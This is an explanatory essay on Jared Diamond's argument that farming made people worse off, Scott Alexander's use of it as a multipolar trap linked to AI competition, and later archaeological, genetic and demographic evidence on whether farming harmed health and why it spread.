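# Agriculture as humanity's worst mistake: Jared Diamond's argument and its use as a model for AI competition

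## What did Diamond argue, and what did Alexander take from it?

Jared Diamond's *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race* (1987) is a three-page magazine essay about the origins of farming. Diamond, then at UCLA's medical school, argued that farming made most people worse off, contrary to the common view that it was humanity's decisive step toward a better life. He argued that it spread despite this because farming groups outnumbered and drove out those that kept hunting and gathering.

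Writers on AI cite the essay because it describes a technology that people could not refuse, even though it harmed most of the people who lived with it. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described this worry in general terms on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that a group with an advantage eventually puts pressure on all the others, which either adopt the advantage or lose their resources to that group.

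Foragers live by hunting and gathering wild food. The agricultural transition is the change from foraging to farming, which began about 12,000 years ago and happened separately in several regions. In a Malthusian trap, more food makes people better off only for a while. They raise more children, and the population grows until it absorbs the gain and living standards fall back to subsistence. The trap is named after the English economist Thomas Malthus, who described it in 1798.

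### The evidence that farming did harm

Diamond argued against what he called the progressivist view, that people took up farming because it gave them more food for less work. He began with living foragers. One group of Bushmen in the Kalahari desert spent only 12 to 19 hours a week obtaining food, though the Adam Smith Institute points out that this leaves out the time they spent processing it. The Hadza of Tanzania spent 14 hours or less. The Bushmen ate about 75 wild plants. In one study they took in 2,140 calories and 93 grams of protein a day, more than the recommended allowance for people of their size, but the researchers measured this in a month when food was plentiful. Diamond thought it almost inconceivable that people with so many foods to fall back on could starve as Irish potato farmers did in the 1840s.

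Diamond recognized that evidence from modern foragers could not settle the matter. They have lived next to farmers for thousands of years, so their lives may be a poor guide to conditions before farming. He therefore turned to paleopathology, the study of disease in ancient remains. His simplest example was the height of skeletons from Greece and Turkey. Toward the end of the ice ages, foragers there averaged 5'9" for men and 5'5" for women. By 3000 BC, after the adoption of farming, the averages had dropped to 5'3" and 5'0". He added that modern Greeks and Turks had still not regained the height of their distant ancestors.

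His most detailed case is Dickson Mounds, a burial site in the Illinois river valley where archaeologists excavated some 800 skeletons. The people there switched from foraging to intensive maize farming around AD 1150, so researchers can compare health before and after the change in one place. George Armelagos and his colleagues found that the farmers had nearly 50% more defects in their tooth enamel than the foragers, a sign of childhood malnutrition. Bone damage from iron-deficiency anemia was four times as common, and bone lesions from infectious disease were three times as common. The farmers' spines also showed more wear, probably from hard labor. Armelagos put life expectancy at birth at about 26 years before the change and 19 after it. The essay gives the differences in enamel defects, anemia and infection only as ratios, so a fourfold rise could mean an increase from 2% of skeletons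 to 8%, or from 20% to 80%. Later researchers have also questioned how directly such bones reflect the health of the living.

Diamond gave three reasons why farming harmed people's health. Foragers ate a varied diet, while early farmers lived on one or a few starchy crops, which provided easily obtained calories but poor nutrition. Because farmers depended on so few crops, they could starve if one failed. Farming also brought people together in crowded settlements that traded with one another, so parasites and infections could spread more easily than among small bands that kept moving camp.

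Diamond also blamed farming for inequality. Foragers store little food and own no herds or orchards, so he argued that they can have no kings or other class living off food taken from others. Farmers store food that an élite can seize. Royal skeletons from tombs at Mycenae in Greece, dating from about 1500 BC, were two or three inches taller than those of commoners and had on average one cavity or missing tooth instead of six. Among Chilean mummies from about AD 1000, the élite had a quarter of the commoners' rate of bone lesions from disease.

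Diamond gives less evidence for inequality between the sexes. He argues that farming women were pregnant more often than forager women, which wore down their health, and notes that among the Chilean mummies more women than men had lesions from infection. He also describes hiring New Guinea villagers to carry supplies and finding one small woman bent under a bag of rice that weighed more than she did, while the men walked ahead with light loads. The Greek skeletons, the Chilean mummies and the New Guinea villagers all come from farming societies, and they show that farmers could be very unequal. To argue that foragers were more equal, Diamond relies on his points about storage and pregnancies and gives no measurements of their equality.

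### How farming spread, step by step

Diamond tried to explain why nearly everyone ended up farming if it was so bad. At the end of the ice ages, he argued, the number of foragers was slowly rising, and each band had to find more food or limit its growth. Some took the first steps toward farming. They could not foresee the consequences, and for a time they had plenty of food.

The plenty did not last, because settled life also let women have children more often. A nomadic mother has to carry each child until it can keep up with the adults, so foragers spaced their children about four years apart, by infanticide and other means. A farming mother could have a child every two years, and many did. Farming could also support more people on the same land. Foragers rarely exceed one person per ten square miles, while farmers average about 100 times that density. The population grew until it caught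 up with the food supply. By then the farming bands were much larger than the bands that still foraged, and they drove them off or killed them. Diamond stressed that foragers lost all their land except what farmers did not want, and that they did not give up their way of life because they saw something better.

Farmers could be sicker than foragers and still multiply, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that women bear children over a span of 20 years, and that foragers give birth every four years and farmers every two. A forager then has five children and a farmer has ten. If two of the forager's five children survive to adulthood, the forager population stays level. For the farming population to grow by 0.5% a year, or about 13% per 25-year generation, slightly under 2.3 of each mother's ten children must survive. Child survival could therefore be 23% among farmers, compared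 with 40% among foragers, and the farming population would still grow faster.

The next example, also illustrative, applies that growth rate to a single valley that can feed 100 foragers or 10,000 farmers, which is Diamond's ratio of population densities. The valley's 100 inhabitants all take up farming, and their population grows by 0.5% a year until it reaches 10,000.

| Years after the switch (approx.) | Farmers | Share of the valley's food limit | People in excess of what foraging could feed |
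|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% | 0 |
| 140 | 200 | 2% | 100 |
| 460 | 1,000 | 10% | 900 |
| 785 | 5,000 | 50% | 4,900 |
| 920 | 10,000 | 100% | 9,900 |

The valley fills in about 920 years. It is never more than a tenth full during the first half of that time, so some eighteen generations can farm without running short of land, and they have little reason to expect a shortage. The last doubling, from 5,000 people to 10,000, takes only about 140 years.

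The way back closes far sooner. After 140 years there are 200 people in a valley that could feed 100 foragers, and half of them would have to leave or starve before the rest could forage again. At that point 98% of the valley's capacity for farmers is still unused. Once there are 10,000 people, a return to a way of life that feeds 100 is out of the question. (Real populations do not grow at a constant rate until the day the food runs out, and many people have mixed farming with foraging. Both would change the dates, and neither would let 10,000 people live on wild food.)

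If 100 people in a neighboring valley have kept foraging, the farmers outnumber them 100 to one when they begin to want more land. Diamond used the same ratio when he wrote that "a hundred malnourished farmers can still outfight one healthy hunter."

Malthus's mechanism explains only part of Diamond's conclusion. Population growth can use up the gains from farming and bring people back to where they started, but it does not by itself explain why they would end up worse off, shorter and sicker than their forager ancestors. To explain that, Diamond needs the poor crops, the crowding and the élites, as well as a change in what limited population. In his account, the burden of carrying small children kept forager numbers down, but farmers no longer had that limit, so hunger and disease limited their numbers instead.

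### Three claims, and two words that do not fit together

The argument contains three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

The welfare claim is that farming made the average person worse off. The competition claim is that farming spread because farming groups outbred, displaced or conquered foragers. The lock-in claim is that no single group could refuse farming, or return to foraging, without being displaced or starving. The welfare and competition claims are independent, since farming could have lowered welfare but spread peacefully, as bands copied their neighbors without seeing the long-run harm, or raised welfare and spread by conquest.

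Economists have treated the first two as separate facts that need a joint explanation. *Health Investment, Environment, and Population Dynamics* (2025) uses a theoretical model to explain how health could worsen while the capacity to support people grew. In the model, households that face more disease devote more labor to protecting themselves, which reduces their output. If they learn from the effort, they keep the improved protection after the original threat has passed, and the land can then support more people than it otherwise would. Sickness is not a benefit in this model, nor is it the reason people took up farming. For Diamond's argument, this means that a rising population is weak evidence of how well people lived.

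The lock-in claim has two parts. Rivals can keep a group from refusing to farm, and population growth can keep it from giving farming up. A band with aggressive farming neighbors may have to farm even while it is still small enough to live on wild food. A farming people alone on an island has no rivals, but it still cannot go back once it has grown too large to live on wild food.

Diamond's evidence is spread very unevenly over the three claims, and nearly all his figures concern welfare. He supports the competition claim with birth intervals and population densities, which show that farmers could have overwhelmed foragers, but he describes no excavated site where they did. His best evidence for the welfare claim, from Dickson Mounds, even fits poorly with the competition claim. He says the people there took up farming themselves, "not by choice but from necessity", to feed their growing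 numbers, yet a few paragraphs later he denies that foragers abandoned their way of life.

Diamond's descriptions of farming as a mistake and as a trap are also in tension. His title calls it a mistake, and near the end he writes that "we" were forced to choose between limiting population and producing more food, and chose wrongly. A mistake implies that someone could have decided otherwise. But he also asks how people "got trapped" by farming, which implies that the decision made no difference, because bands that rejected farming lost their land to those that adopted it. *Agriculture was a mistake* (2016), a blog post on the essay, complains that Diamond never defines "mistake" or says what a successful species would look like.

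Whether "mistake" is the right word depends partly on who was choosing. The first bands to farm may have made a mistake in the ordinary sense, since they had an alternative and misjudged the consequences. Bands that took up farming later, with farmers already on their borders, made no mistake if the alternative was destruction. The "we" in Diamond's sentence is humanity as a whole, which never chose anything, because no body could have decided for all the bands at once. Applied to humanity, "mistake" can only mean that the outcome was bad.

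Whether farming was a mistake depends on whether one judges by the typical life or by the total good in all lives. The full title of the blog post makes an exception for the seven billion people who would not exist without farming. Diamond compares the life of a typical farmer with that of a typical forager, and on that measure a valley of 10,000 farmers is worse than one of 100 foragers. Someone who thinks that the 10,000 hard lives contain more good in total than the 100 easier ones could accept every figure in Diamond's essay and still not call farming a mistake.

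### Farming as one trap among many

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog *Slate Star Codex*, adopted Diamond's idea of a trap, but not his claim that farming was a mistake. In his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), he asks why societies keep arrangements that nearly everyone in them dislikes. His answer is the multipolar trap, in which each competitor gains by sacrificing something that all of them value, so that all end up worse off and none can stop alone. He calls the forces that produce such traps Moloch, a name from an Allen Ginsberg poem. He uses the name as a metaphor because he finds that picturing the system as a person makes it easier to notice that nobody is in charge of it.

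Alexander lists fourteen examples, and farming is the seventh, just before arms races. The fourth, a fable about rats, shows best how he connects Malthus with competition. A few rats arrive on an island full of food and have time to make art. They multiply until the food runs short. One sect then gives up art to spend more time scrounging, and its members die a little less often than the rest. After some generations, no rat makes art. A sect that limited itself to two offspring per couple would also disappear, because its neighbors would outnumber it. Diamond's bands that chose to limit their growth are in the same position as that sect.

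Alexander discusses farming in only a few sentences. He cites Diamond's phrase, then writes, "Whether or not it was a mistake, it wasn't an accident". He argues that farming civilizations outcompeted nomadic ones and were bound to. Foragers may have had more enjoyable and longer lives, he says, but when competition between peoples is intense enough, everyone takes the more competitive option or loses, as the Comanche did. He says that someone with a god's-eye view, able to direct all the tribes at once, would have kept them all foraging, but each tribe on its own could only take up farming or die. The Comanche, the only losing people he names, are an odd example because they were mounted nomads whom the United States Army defeated in the 1870s. Their defeat is better evidence about the power of an industrial state than about the first farmers.

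Alexander draws a general rule from his examples. Competitors are all trying to get more of one thing, and a chance arises to get more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who take the chance prosper, and the rest die out. Eventually everyone has made the sacrifice, so nobody is ahead and everyone is worse off than before. This repeats until nothing is left to trade away. In the case of farming, groups compete to feed more people and send more of them to fight, and they give up health, leisure and equality to do so. Once all the neighbors farm too, farming gives no group an edge. Alexander also names four things that have so far restrained the process, and predicts that technology, especially AI, will weaken them.

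Unlike most of Alexander's other examples, farming could not be safely abandoned by agreement once the population had grown, a difference he does not mention. Countries in an arms race could all agree to disarm and spend the money on schools and hospitals the next year, but if all the farmers in the full valley agreed to stop farming, nearly all of them would starve. The tribes could have kept everyone foraging only by agreeing to it near the beginning, before their numbers grew, when the first farmers were enjoying their abundance and did not want an agreement.

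Of the three claims, Alexander needs the competition claim and the part of the lock-in claim about refusing to farm, and he states both without qualification. He doesn't need the point that farmers cannot go back, because his tribes choose only once. He qualifies the welfare claim with "maybe", but later in the same sentence he refers to farming "with all its disease and oppression and pestilence" as if the claim were settled.

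Alexander's general rule rests on thirteen other examples, so it would still hold if farming turned out not to have made people worse off. Farming would no longer be an example of it, because a practice that spreads by making groups stronger and also makes their members better off is an ordinary improvement rather than a trap. However, Alexander doesn't need Diamond's full claim that farming made the average life worse. Farming would still fit the rule if farmers lost something they cared about, such as free time or freedom from rulers, because keeping it would have made their groups weaker. That would be enough even if they gained in other ways and the average life was no worse.

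## Did farming make people worse off?

One of Diamond's sources was *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984), edited by Mark Nathan Cohen and George Armelagos. Its contributors compared skeletons from before and after the change to farming in 21 societies, and health declined in 19 of them. Amanda Mummert later led a global review of such studies. According to *Dawn of agriculture took toll on health* (2011), her team found that people became shorter and less healthy wherever they took up farming and whatever they grew.

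The studies are less uniform than that. Discover's *Grain, disease, and innovation* quotes the review's finding that a majority of studies showed a drop in height, but says the review's abstract makes the conclusion look more clear-cut than it is. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* lists regions where height held steady or rose, including some where people took up wet-rice farming. Armelagos also co-wrote the review, so it is not an independent check on the 1984 book. Still, later work has mostly agreed with it. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* attributes the usual decline to poor diet, famine and infection, much the same causes Diamond gave.

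### Height and genes

Children who are often hungry or ill grow less, so a drop in adult height suggests that childhood became harder. But genes account for about 80% of the variation in height within many modern populations. In Europe, farming arrived largely with migrants from the Near East. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* found that Europe's foragers were genetically tall and that genetic height dropped sharply when farming arrived. Europe's early farmers may therefore have been shorter because of their ancestry rather than harder childhoods.

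In *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the two explanations. They used DNA and bone-based height estimates for 167 adults who lived in Europe between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago. From each person's DNA they calculated a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many gene variants associated with height in present-day Europeans. They then checked whether people in each period were taller or shorter than their scores predicted. People of the Neolithic, the period of Europe's first farmers, were shorter than predicted, and earlier foragers were taller. The gap was 3.82 cm. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time.

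This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Only 23 of the 167 people lived before farming. The score explained about 8% of the variation in height, so correcting for it could remove only a small part of any genetic difference between foragers and farmers. The raw gap was about 4 cm, and the correction hardly changed it. When Marciniak and colleagues added a broader measure of ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 cm, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time.

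A larger study suggests that the drop in height was even smaller. Micó Pérez, Oliart Caravatti and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence*, measured the thighbones of 659 people from western Eurasia whose genomes were already available. Neolithic people were only modestly shorter than the foragers just before them, and genes explained at least part of the difference. Earlier studies without DNA had put the drop at around 10 cm in western Europe and the eastern Mediterranean, and Diamond cited a drop of 15 cm for men in Greece and Turkey.

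Living conditions probably affected height as well as genes. Scimex's *Environmental stress rather than genetics influenced height differences in early Neolithic people* describes a study of 1,535 Neolithic Europeans. In north-central Europe, the women were short even though their genetic scores for height were identical to the men's, so their living conditions probably stunted them. *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians* reports that height in South Asia fell steeply between the last foragers and the populations that followed them, by 1.2 standard deviations, or about 36 mm of thighbone length in men. It then declined slowly until the 20th century.

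A loss of a few centimeters in height beyond what genes explain is plausible for Europe, where the evidence is best. Diamond's figures make the damage look considerably larger.

### A decline that began before farming

In most regions, body size fell before anyone there farmed, which suggests that farming did not start the decline. Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues (2023) found this in *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* by estimating height from 3,507 skeletons at 366 sites and plotting it by date, without first sorting people into foragers and farmers. Average height was lowest between 8,000 and 6,000 years ago and then recovered, but the pattern varied widely between regions.

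| Region | How farming began | What happened to height |
|---|---|---|
| Levant | People domesticated local plants and animals over millennia | Men's fell from 20,000 to 9,000 years ago, then held steady for 6,000 years |
| China | People domesticated local crops and kept foraging for a long time | Steady, apart from a late decline among women |
| South Asia | Crops came from both east and west | Fell throughout the last 10,000 years |
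| Nile Valley | A ready-made set of crops and animals came from the Levant | No clear trend |
| Southern Europe | Farming arrived quickly, partly with migrants | Fell until 6,000 years ago, then held steady |
| Central Europe | Migrants brought it | Rose from 8,000 to 5,000 years ago |
| Northern Europe | It arrived late and spread slowly | Rose from 7,000 years ago |

Stock and colleagues suggest that bodies changed least where people domesticated their own plants and moved to farming gradually. In central and northern Europe, people grew taller at about the time that natural selection favored the ability to digest milk in adulthood, and Stock and colleagues tentatively attribute this growth to milk. Micó Pérez and colleagues provide some support by showing that ancient people with the gene variant for this ability were taller, although the variant makes no difference to height today.

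People in the Levant were cultivating cereals more intensively by about 13,000 years ago and storing grain by 11,000 years ago. Part of the men's decline therefore happened during the slow beginnings of farming, not before them.

The dates are clearer in Italy and the surrounding islands. Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues (2023), in *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, collected height and weight estimates for 383 people across 30,000 years. Average height fell slowly for millennia, began to fall faster about 9,000 years ago and reached its lowest point about 6,500 years ago. Farming arrived around 8,100 years ago, after the faster decline had begun. The chemistry of nearly 2,000 skeletons showed no significant change in diet at that point. This fits poorly with Diamond's emphasis on starchy crops, though the method gives only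 a rough picture of diet and would miss a shortage of vitamins. Parkinson and colleagues think that infection and more frequent childbearing may have taken energy away from growth.

Farming probably made an existing decline in health worse in many places. Cohen had noticed that the last foragers were smaller and sicker than their distant ancestors, but still healthier than the farmers who came after them. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, studied 407 adult skeletons from central and southeastern Europe and found impaired growth followed by some 6,000 years of gradual recovery. The earlier decline matters for the welfare claim because the bands that first planted crops gave up a life already harder than the one their ancestors had led 10,000 years before.

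### Why healthier people can leave sicker-looking skeletons

Illness marks bone only if the person lives long enough for the mark to form. A child who dies of an infection within days has the same clean skeleton as a child who never caught it. Wood, Milner and colleagues (1992) therefore concluded in *The Osteological Paradox* that a healthier population may leave more bones with scars.

Suppose an archaeologist finds scars on 20% of the foragers in one cemetery and 70% of the farmers in another. The table gives two invented histories that would each produce those percentages.

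| What happened | Group | Children who fall ill, per 100 | Survive with scars | Die with clean bones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming saved lives | Foragers | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| | Farmers | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Farming spread disease | Foragers | 29 | 20 | 9 |
| | Farmers | 100 | 70 | 30 |

The same share of scarred bones fits two opposite explanations. In one, every child in both groups caught the disease, and farming cut the deaths from 80 to 30. In the other, farming made the disease more than three times as common and raised the deaths from 9 to 30.

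Ages at death should help, because foragers who lost 80 of every 100 children would have buried far more of them, but the ages in a cemetery also depend on whether the population was growing. If 40% of people die at about age two and the rest at about 40, the average age at death in a steady population is 25. If births rise by 0.5% a year, the infants who die belong to a larger generation than the adults who die, so the average falls to 23 even though nobody's chances of survival have changed. On these assumptions, population growth would have to be about 2% a year to explain all of the seven-year drop in Armelagos's estimate for Dickson Mounds. That is very fast for a prehistoric people, so some of the drop was probably real.

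Height is open to the same doubt as scars. A group that keeps more of its stunted children alive will have shorter adults.

Cohen, one of the commentators on the 1992 paper, did not accept that the bones are so ambiguous. He continued to argue that illness increased and life expectancy fell with farming, and he also cited evidence that did not come from skeletons. Studies of how much food people get for their effort indicate that hunting large game yields the most energy for the work, and that later methods, including cereal farming, yielded less. This is a good reason to doubt that people took up farming because it made life easier, though it bears less directly on disease.

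The dispute is still open. McFadden, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Optimism to Opportunity*, write that nobody has resolved the paradox and that most researchers mention it and then interpret lesions much as before. Researchers also invoke it more often when a result surprises them than when it fits their expectations. Some have made progress by separating active lesions from healed ones. In medieval London, people with active lesions on the surface of their bones tended to die earlier than their peers, and people with healed lesions lived longer. But similar evidence can point in opposite directions. Ancestral Puebloans with enamel defects died younger, whereas children from medieval Ireland with more signs of stress had survived longer. McFadden and colleagues want to use computer simulations of whole populations to find out which combinations of disease, death and birth could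 produce a given set of skeletons.

### What living people reveal about the lesions

Diamond's figure for anemia at Dickson Mounds came from porous patches on the skull. Anderson, Blackwell and colleagues looked for such patches in CT scans of 375 Tsimane adults aged about 40 and over (*Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers*, 2025). The Tsimane live in the Bolivian Amazon, where they grow crops, hunt and fish. About 12% of the adults had porous patches on the vault of the skull, and 6% had them in the eye sockets. Neither kind predicted a person's level of hemoglobin, the blood protein that is low in anemia.

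Archaeologists therefore have no good reason to read these patches as a sign that an adult was anemic. The result is much less informative about childhood anemia, because the patches form mostly in the first ten years of life and the physicians tested the participants' blood decades later, by which time an anemic child could have recovered. One participant had normal hemoglobin as an adult despite skull changes that doctors regard as a sure sign of severe childhood anemia. Anemia is common among Tsimane children, and Anderson and colleagues do not rule it out as the cause of the patches. The lesions at Dickson Mounds could still mean that more children there were anemic after the switch to maize.

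The patches in the eye sockets were associated with signs of a worn-down immune system, but only seven of the 196 people who had the relevant blood tests had these patches. The patches on the skull vault were not associated with any measure of poor health. The sample also leaves out everyone who died young, and nearly a quarter of Tsimane die in childhood.

Other health markers are mixed for the first farmers. A study of the Levant, reported in Archaeology magazine, found ear infections in almost 70% of foragers, 55% of the earliest farmers and 80% of people who lived about 6,000 years ago. People at Çatalhöyük, an early farming town in Turkey, had less severe enamel defects than foragers of the last ice age, according to *3D enamel profilometry reveals faster growth but similar stress severity*. Osteoarthritis, a sign of years of hard work, was more common in foragers than in farmers, according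 to lecture slides from the University of Utah, but Armelagos found the opposite in the spines at Dickson Mounds. If farmers' health was good at first and worsened later, that would fit Diamond's account of early plenty quite well.

### Work and free time

Richard Lee, the anthropologist who found that the Bushmen spent 12 to 19 hours a week getting food, later added about 6 hours for making and mending tools and about 19 for housework such as preparing food and fetching firewood. The total came to roughly 42 hours a week.

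The lower figure had already become famous. In the 1960s the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins called foragers "the original affluent society", arguing that they wanted little and could satisfy those wants with little work. In a 2000 article, the anthropologist David Kaplan objected that Sahlins relied on a few short studies (Lee's original count lasted four weeks) and on a definition of work that left out cooking and toolmaking. He also pointed to hunger and high infant mortality among the people Sahlins called affluent.

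The Bushmen's 42-hour week includes cooking and mending tools, which farmers also have to do, so it does not show that farmers worked less. A fair comparison counts the same tasks for both. Mark Dyble and colleagues came close to this in 2019 with the Agta of the Philippines, some of whom still live mainly by foraging while others have moved toward farming. They recorded what 359 people in ten camps were doing at different times of day. Those who mainly farmed worked about 30 hours a week, compared with 20 for those who mainly foraged. Women in the camps that farmed most had about half as much leisure as women in camps that only foraged. The camps may differ in other ways, and today's Agta trade and work for wages, which the first farmers did not. Even so, the study supports Diamond's claim about leisure much better than the Bushman hours do.

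### Children's deaths and inequality

Free time is only one part of a good life, and foragers lose many of their children. In 2007, Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan compiled records from living populations and found that 57% of children in foraging groups survived to age 15, compared with 64% in groups that combine foraging with gardening. These gardeners live in small communities, so their survival rates may not apply to crowded farming villages, but nothing in the figures suggests that growing food in itself raises child mortality. *The evolution of health inequalities in the western world* puts life expectancy among early foragers at 20 to 40 years, a range that includes Armelagos's estimate for the foragers at Dickson Mounds.

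Early farmers were also violent. Ohio State University's *How the last 12,000 years have shaped what humans are today* cites research finding that about 10% of people in early farming communities in western and central Europe died of injuries. That figure does not show that farming made violence worse without a comparable one for the foragers before them.

Farming helped to make possible the élites that Diamond blamed on it, but many generations farmed without them. In 2025 Timothy Kohler and colleagues used differences in house size to measure inequality in wealth, drawing on more than 47,000 dwellings at over 1,100 sites. They found that lasting inequality typically appeared more than a thousand years after people began to cultivate plants. It was associated with a shortage of land and with large settlements that dominated smaller ones, and villages outside such networks stayed fairly equal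 long after they had adopted farming. House sizes don't show how men and women shared work and food within a household, which was Diamond's other complaint about inequality.

### Average welfare and total welfare

Even if the average farmer lived worse than the average forager, farming could still have increased the total good in all lives, depending on how many more farmers there were and how bad their lives were. W. W. Norton's *The Impact of Transitions to Agriculture* estimates that farming let 10 to 100 times as many people live on the same land. Diamond's hundredfold difference in population density is at the top of that range.

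In the earlier example, 10,000 farmers replace 100 foragers in a valley. Suppose a forager's life scores 10 and a farmer's scores 1, where zero marks a life no better than never having lived. Average welfare then falls by 90%, while total welfare rises from 1,000 to 10,000. If the valley could feed only ten times as many farmers as foragers, the totals would be equal. If a farmer's life scored minus 1, farming would be worse by either measure, and every additional farmer would lower the total.

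Philosophers disagree about whether to measure total or average wellbeing. Using the total implies that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one of excellent lives, which Derek Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion". People who find that unacceptable may prefer the average, but by that measure it is bad to add a happy person to a population of slightly happier people, even if nobody else is affected.

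The average also depends on whom it includes. In the earlier example with invented birth rates, 60% of foragers and 77% of farmers die as children. Farming would look much worse in an average over everyone born than in one over adults, and the height studies measured adults.

Even a complete set of skeletons would not be enough to score each person's well-being. Reitsema and McIlvaine (2014), in *Reconciling stress and health*, note that well-being is difficult to measure in living people and more so in past populations. Bones can show that a farmer was short or had been ill as a child, but not whether she was glad to be alive, which matters more than her height to anyone who judges by total well-being.

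## Did farming spread because farmers outcompeted foragers?

Diamond's account of how farming spread begins with births. Researchers can observe how settling affects births among the Agta, because some families still move between temporary camps while others have settled. Page, Viguier and colleagues tested the blood of 345 Agta and compared births and child deaths across camps in *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers suggest adaptive mechanism for the Neolithic expansion* (2016). Settled people had more viral infections and intestinal worms, and child mortality was 63% higher in permanent camps than in temporary ones. Settled women still had more births and more surviving children overall.

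Settled mothers' reproductive advantage may be small. *Demography of grandmothering* gives lifetime fertility as 7.7 births for settled Agta mothers and 6.6 for mobile ones. If 70% of mobile mothers' children survive to adulthood, 60% of settled mothers' children must survive for both groups to raise the same number. If mortality were 63% higher among settled children than among mobile ones, only 51% would survive. Page and colleagues estimated reproductive success separately, so their result does not depend on this calculation, but higher mortality could easily cancel a gain in births of this size.

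Poor health and population growth can go together. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* proposes that farming supplied more energy but also brought more infection, so farmers' bodies put more energy into immunity and childbearing and less into their own growth. This would explain both shorter adults and larger families. Parkinson and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for Italy.

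Some of the Agta's illness probably comes from modern conditions, such as dirty river water near towns. Other peoples do not all follow the Agta's pattern. Page, Ringen and colleagues (2024), in *Women's subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters*, analyzed records of 10,250 women in 27 societies. Average fertility was about 4.6 children among foragers, 5.6 among small-scale gardeners and 4.1 among intensive farmers, but the groups overlapped so much that a society's category was a poor guide to its fertility. The pattern was clearer among women in the same society. Those who spent one standard deviation more of their working time on farming had about a third of a child more on average, though the effect was weak or absent in some societies.

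An extra third of a child per couple is a much smaller effect than Diamond's doubling of the birth rate, but it would be enough over time. If 60% of children survive to adulthood, that adds 0.2 adults per couple, or 10% per generation. A population growing at that rate increases tenfold in about 600 years.

The first farming populations may have grown much faster than that. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* attributes to Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel the theory that populations at first grew by 1% to 2% a year as births increased, and that deaths, especially among infants, then rose to match births and growth stopped. At those rates, the valley in the earlier example would fill in 230 to 460 years instead of 920. The theory also fits Diamond's account of early plenty followed by hardship.

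### Migrating farmers and converted foragers

High birth rates explain how farmers became numerous, but not what happened to the foragers. Farmers could have moved in and replaced them, or foragers could have taken up farming themselves. Either process would leave farming villages where there had once been camps, so archaeologists struggled for decades to tell which had happened. Ancient DNA has made this much easier because it can show whether a region's early farmers descended from migrants or from local foragers.

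Farming spread through much of Europe because farmers moved in. Most of the ancestry of Europe's early farmers came from what is now Turkey. Forager ancestry shrank to a minority share but survived because the two populations had children together. In *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin linked to evidence of the Neolithic decline*, Seersholm, Ramsøe and colleagues (2026) found that a handful of the people buried around 3200 BC at Bury, a stone tomb north of Paris, had noticeably more forager ancestry than the rest. By then, farmers had lived in the region for well over a thousand years.

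In the Near East, one of the regions where farming began, it seems to have spread between peoples without one replacing the other. In 2016 Iosif Lazaridis and colleagues reported that the first farmers of the southern Levant and the Zagros mountains in Iran were genetically distinct, and that each group descended largely from local foragers. Farming also began separately in at least six to ten places, according to *Spread of the cycles*, and *Unravelling domestication* argues that no single cause can account for its origins in tropical forests, deserts and high mountains.

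Only the European pattern shows farmers displacing foragers. When foragers take up farming themselves, their way of life disappears, but they and their descendants keep their land. The claim that farmers outcompeted foragers therefore fits Europe well but fits the Levant and Iran poorly. Even in Europe, DNA shows who had descendants but not why the foragers declined. Farmers might have killed them, infected them with diseases, or had more children on land that few foragers used.

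DNA also can't show whether foragers who took up farming did so freely. A band that plants crops because its neighbors have fenced off the hunting grounds leaves the same genetic record as one that plants them out of curiosity. Recent history has examples of both replacement and conversion under pressure. *Alcohol consumption, life history and extinction risk among Raute hunter–gatherers from Nepal* reports that most forager groups in Australia and the Andaman Islands died out as outsiders expanded, while groups elsewhere settled down and survived as peoples. Those outsiders included colonial powers, with guns and diseases that early farmers did not have. The lock-in claim covers conversion under pressure as well as displacement, so it could be true where the strict form of the competition claim is false.

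### Less food for an hour's work

Farming probably did not produce more food than foraging for the same effort, as Cohen argued, so foragers who chose to farm probably had some other reason. In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging*, the economist Samuel Bowles (2011) compared records of foragers with records of farmers who used only hand tools. He counted the work of husking and grinding grain, and the work spent on seed and on grain that spoiled in storage. Growing cereals yielded about 1,040 calories per hour and foraging about 1,660. After he allowed for the risk of a failed harvest and the wait for the crop, farming returned slightly under three-fifths as much as foraging.

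The estimate is rough because returns from foraging varied widely between groups, but most of the known biases favor the farmers. Recent farmers have metal tools and crops improved by thousands of years of selection, and recent foragers live mostly on land that farmers did not want. The first farmers had more land to choose from than recent farmers, which biases the estimate against farming, so Bowles raised the farming figures by 8%.

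Foragers could still have gained from a little farming. Suppose a band gets 3,000 calories an hour from large game, 1,500 from nuts and 600 from wild seeds, and planting yields 1,000. The band gains by planting instead of collecting seeds, but loses if it gives up nuts or game to plant. This explains why many peoples farmed part-time for thousands of years. Full-time farming is harder to explain, because the last wild foods people gave up would have been the best ones.

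Bowles suggests that full-time farming was worthwhile in a few places with unusually good conditions, and that those groups then expanded. Settled life made children easier to raise. Farmers also had stored food and livestock worth stealing, which gave them a reason to invest in weapons that they could then use against their neighbors. This is close to Diamond's account, but Bowles offers it as a possible explanation and does not test it. His measurements support it only indirectly, by weakening the rival view that farming spread because it was an easier way to live.

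Farming also needed rules about ownership. People who plant in spring waste their work if anyone may take the grain in autumn, and many foragers expect food to be shared. In 2013 Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi published a mathematical model of this problem. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary (2013), neither farming nor private property could have produced the other on its own, so the two must have evolved together. Crops and stored food are easier to mark off and defend than scattered wild plants, and secure possession makes planting worthwhile.

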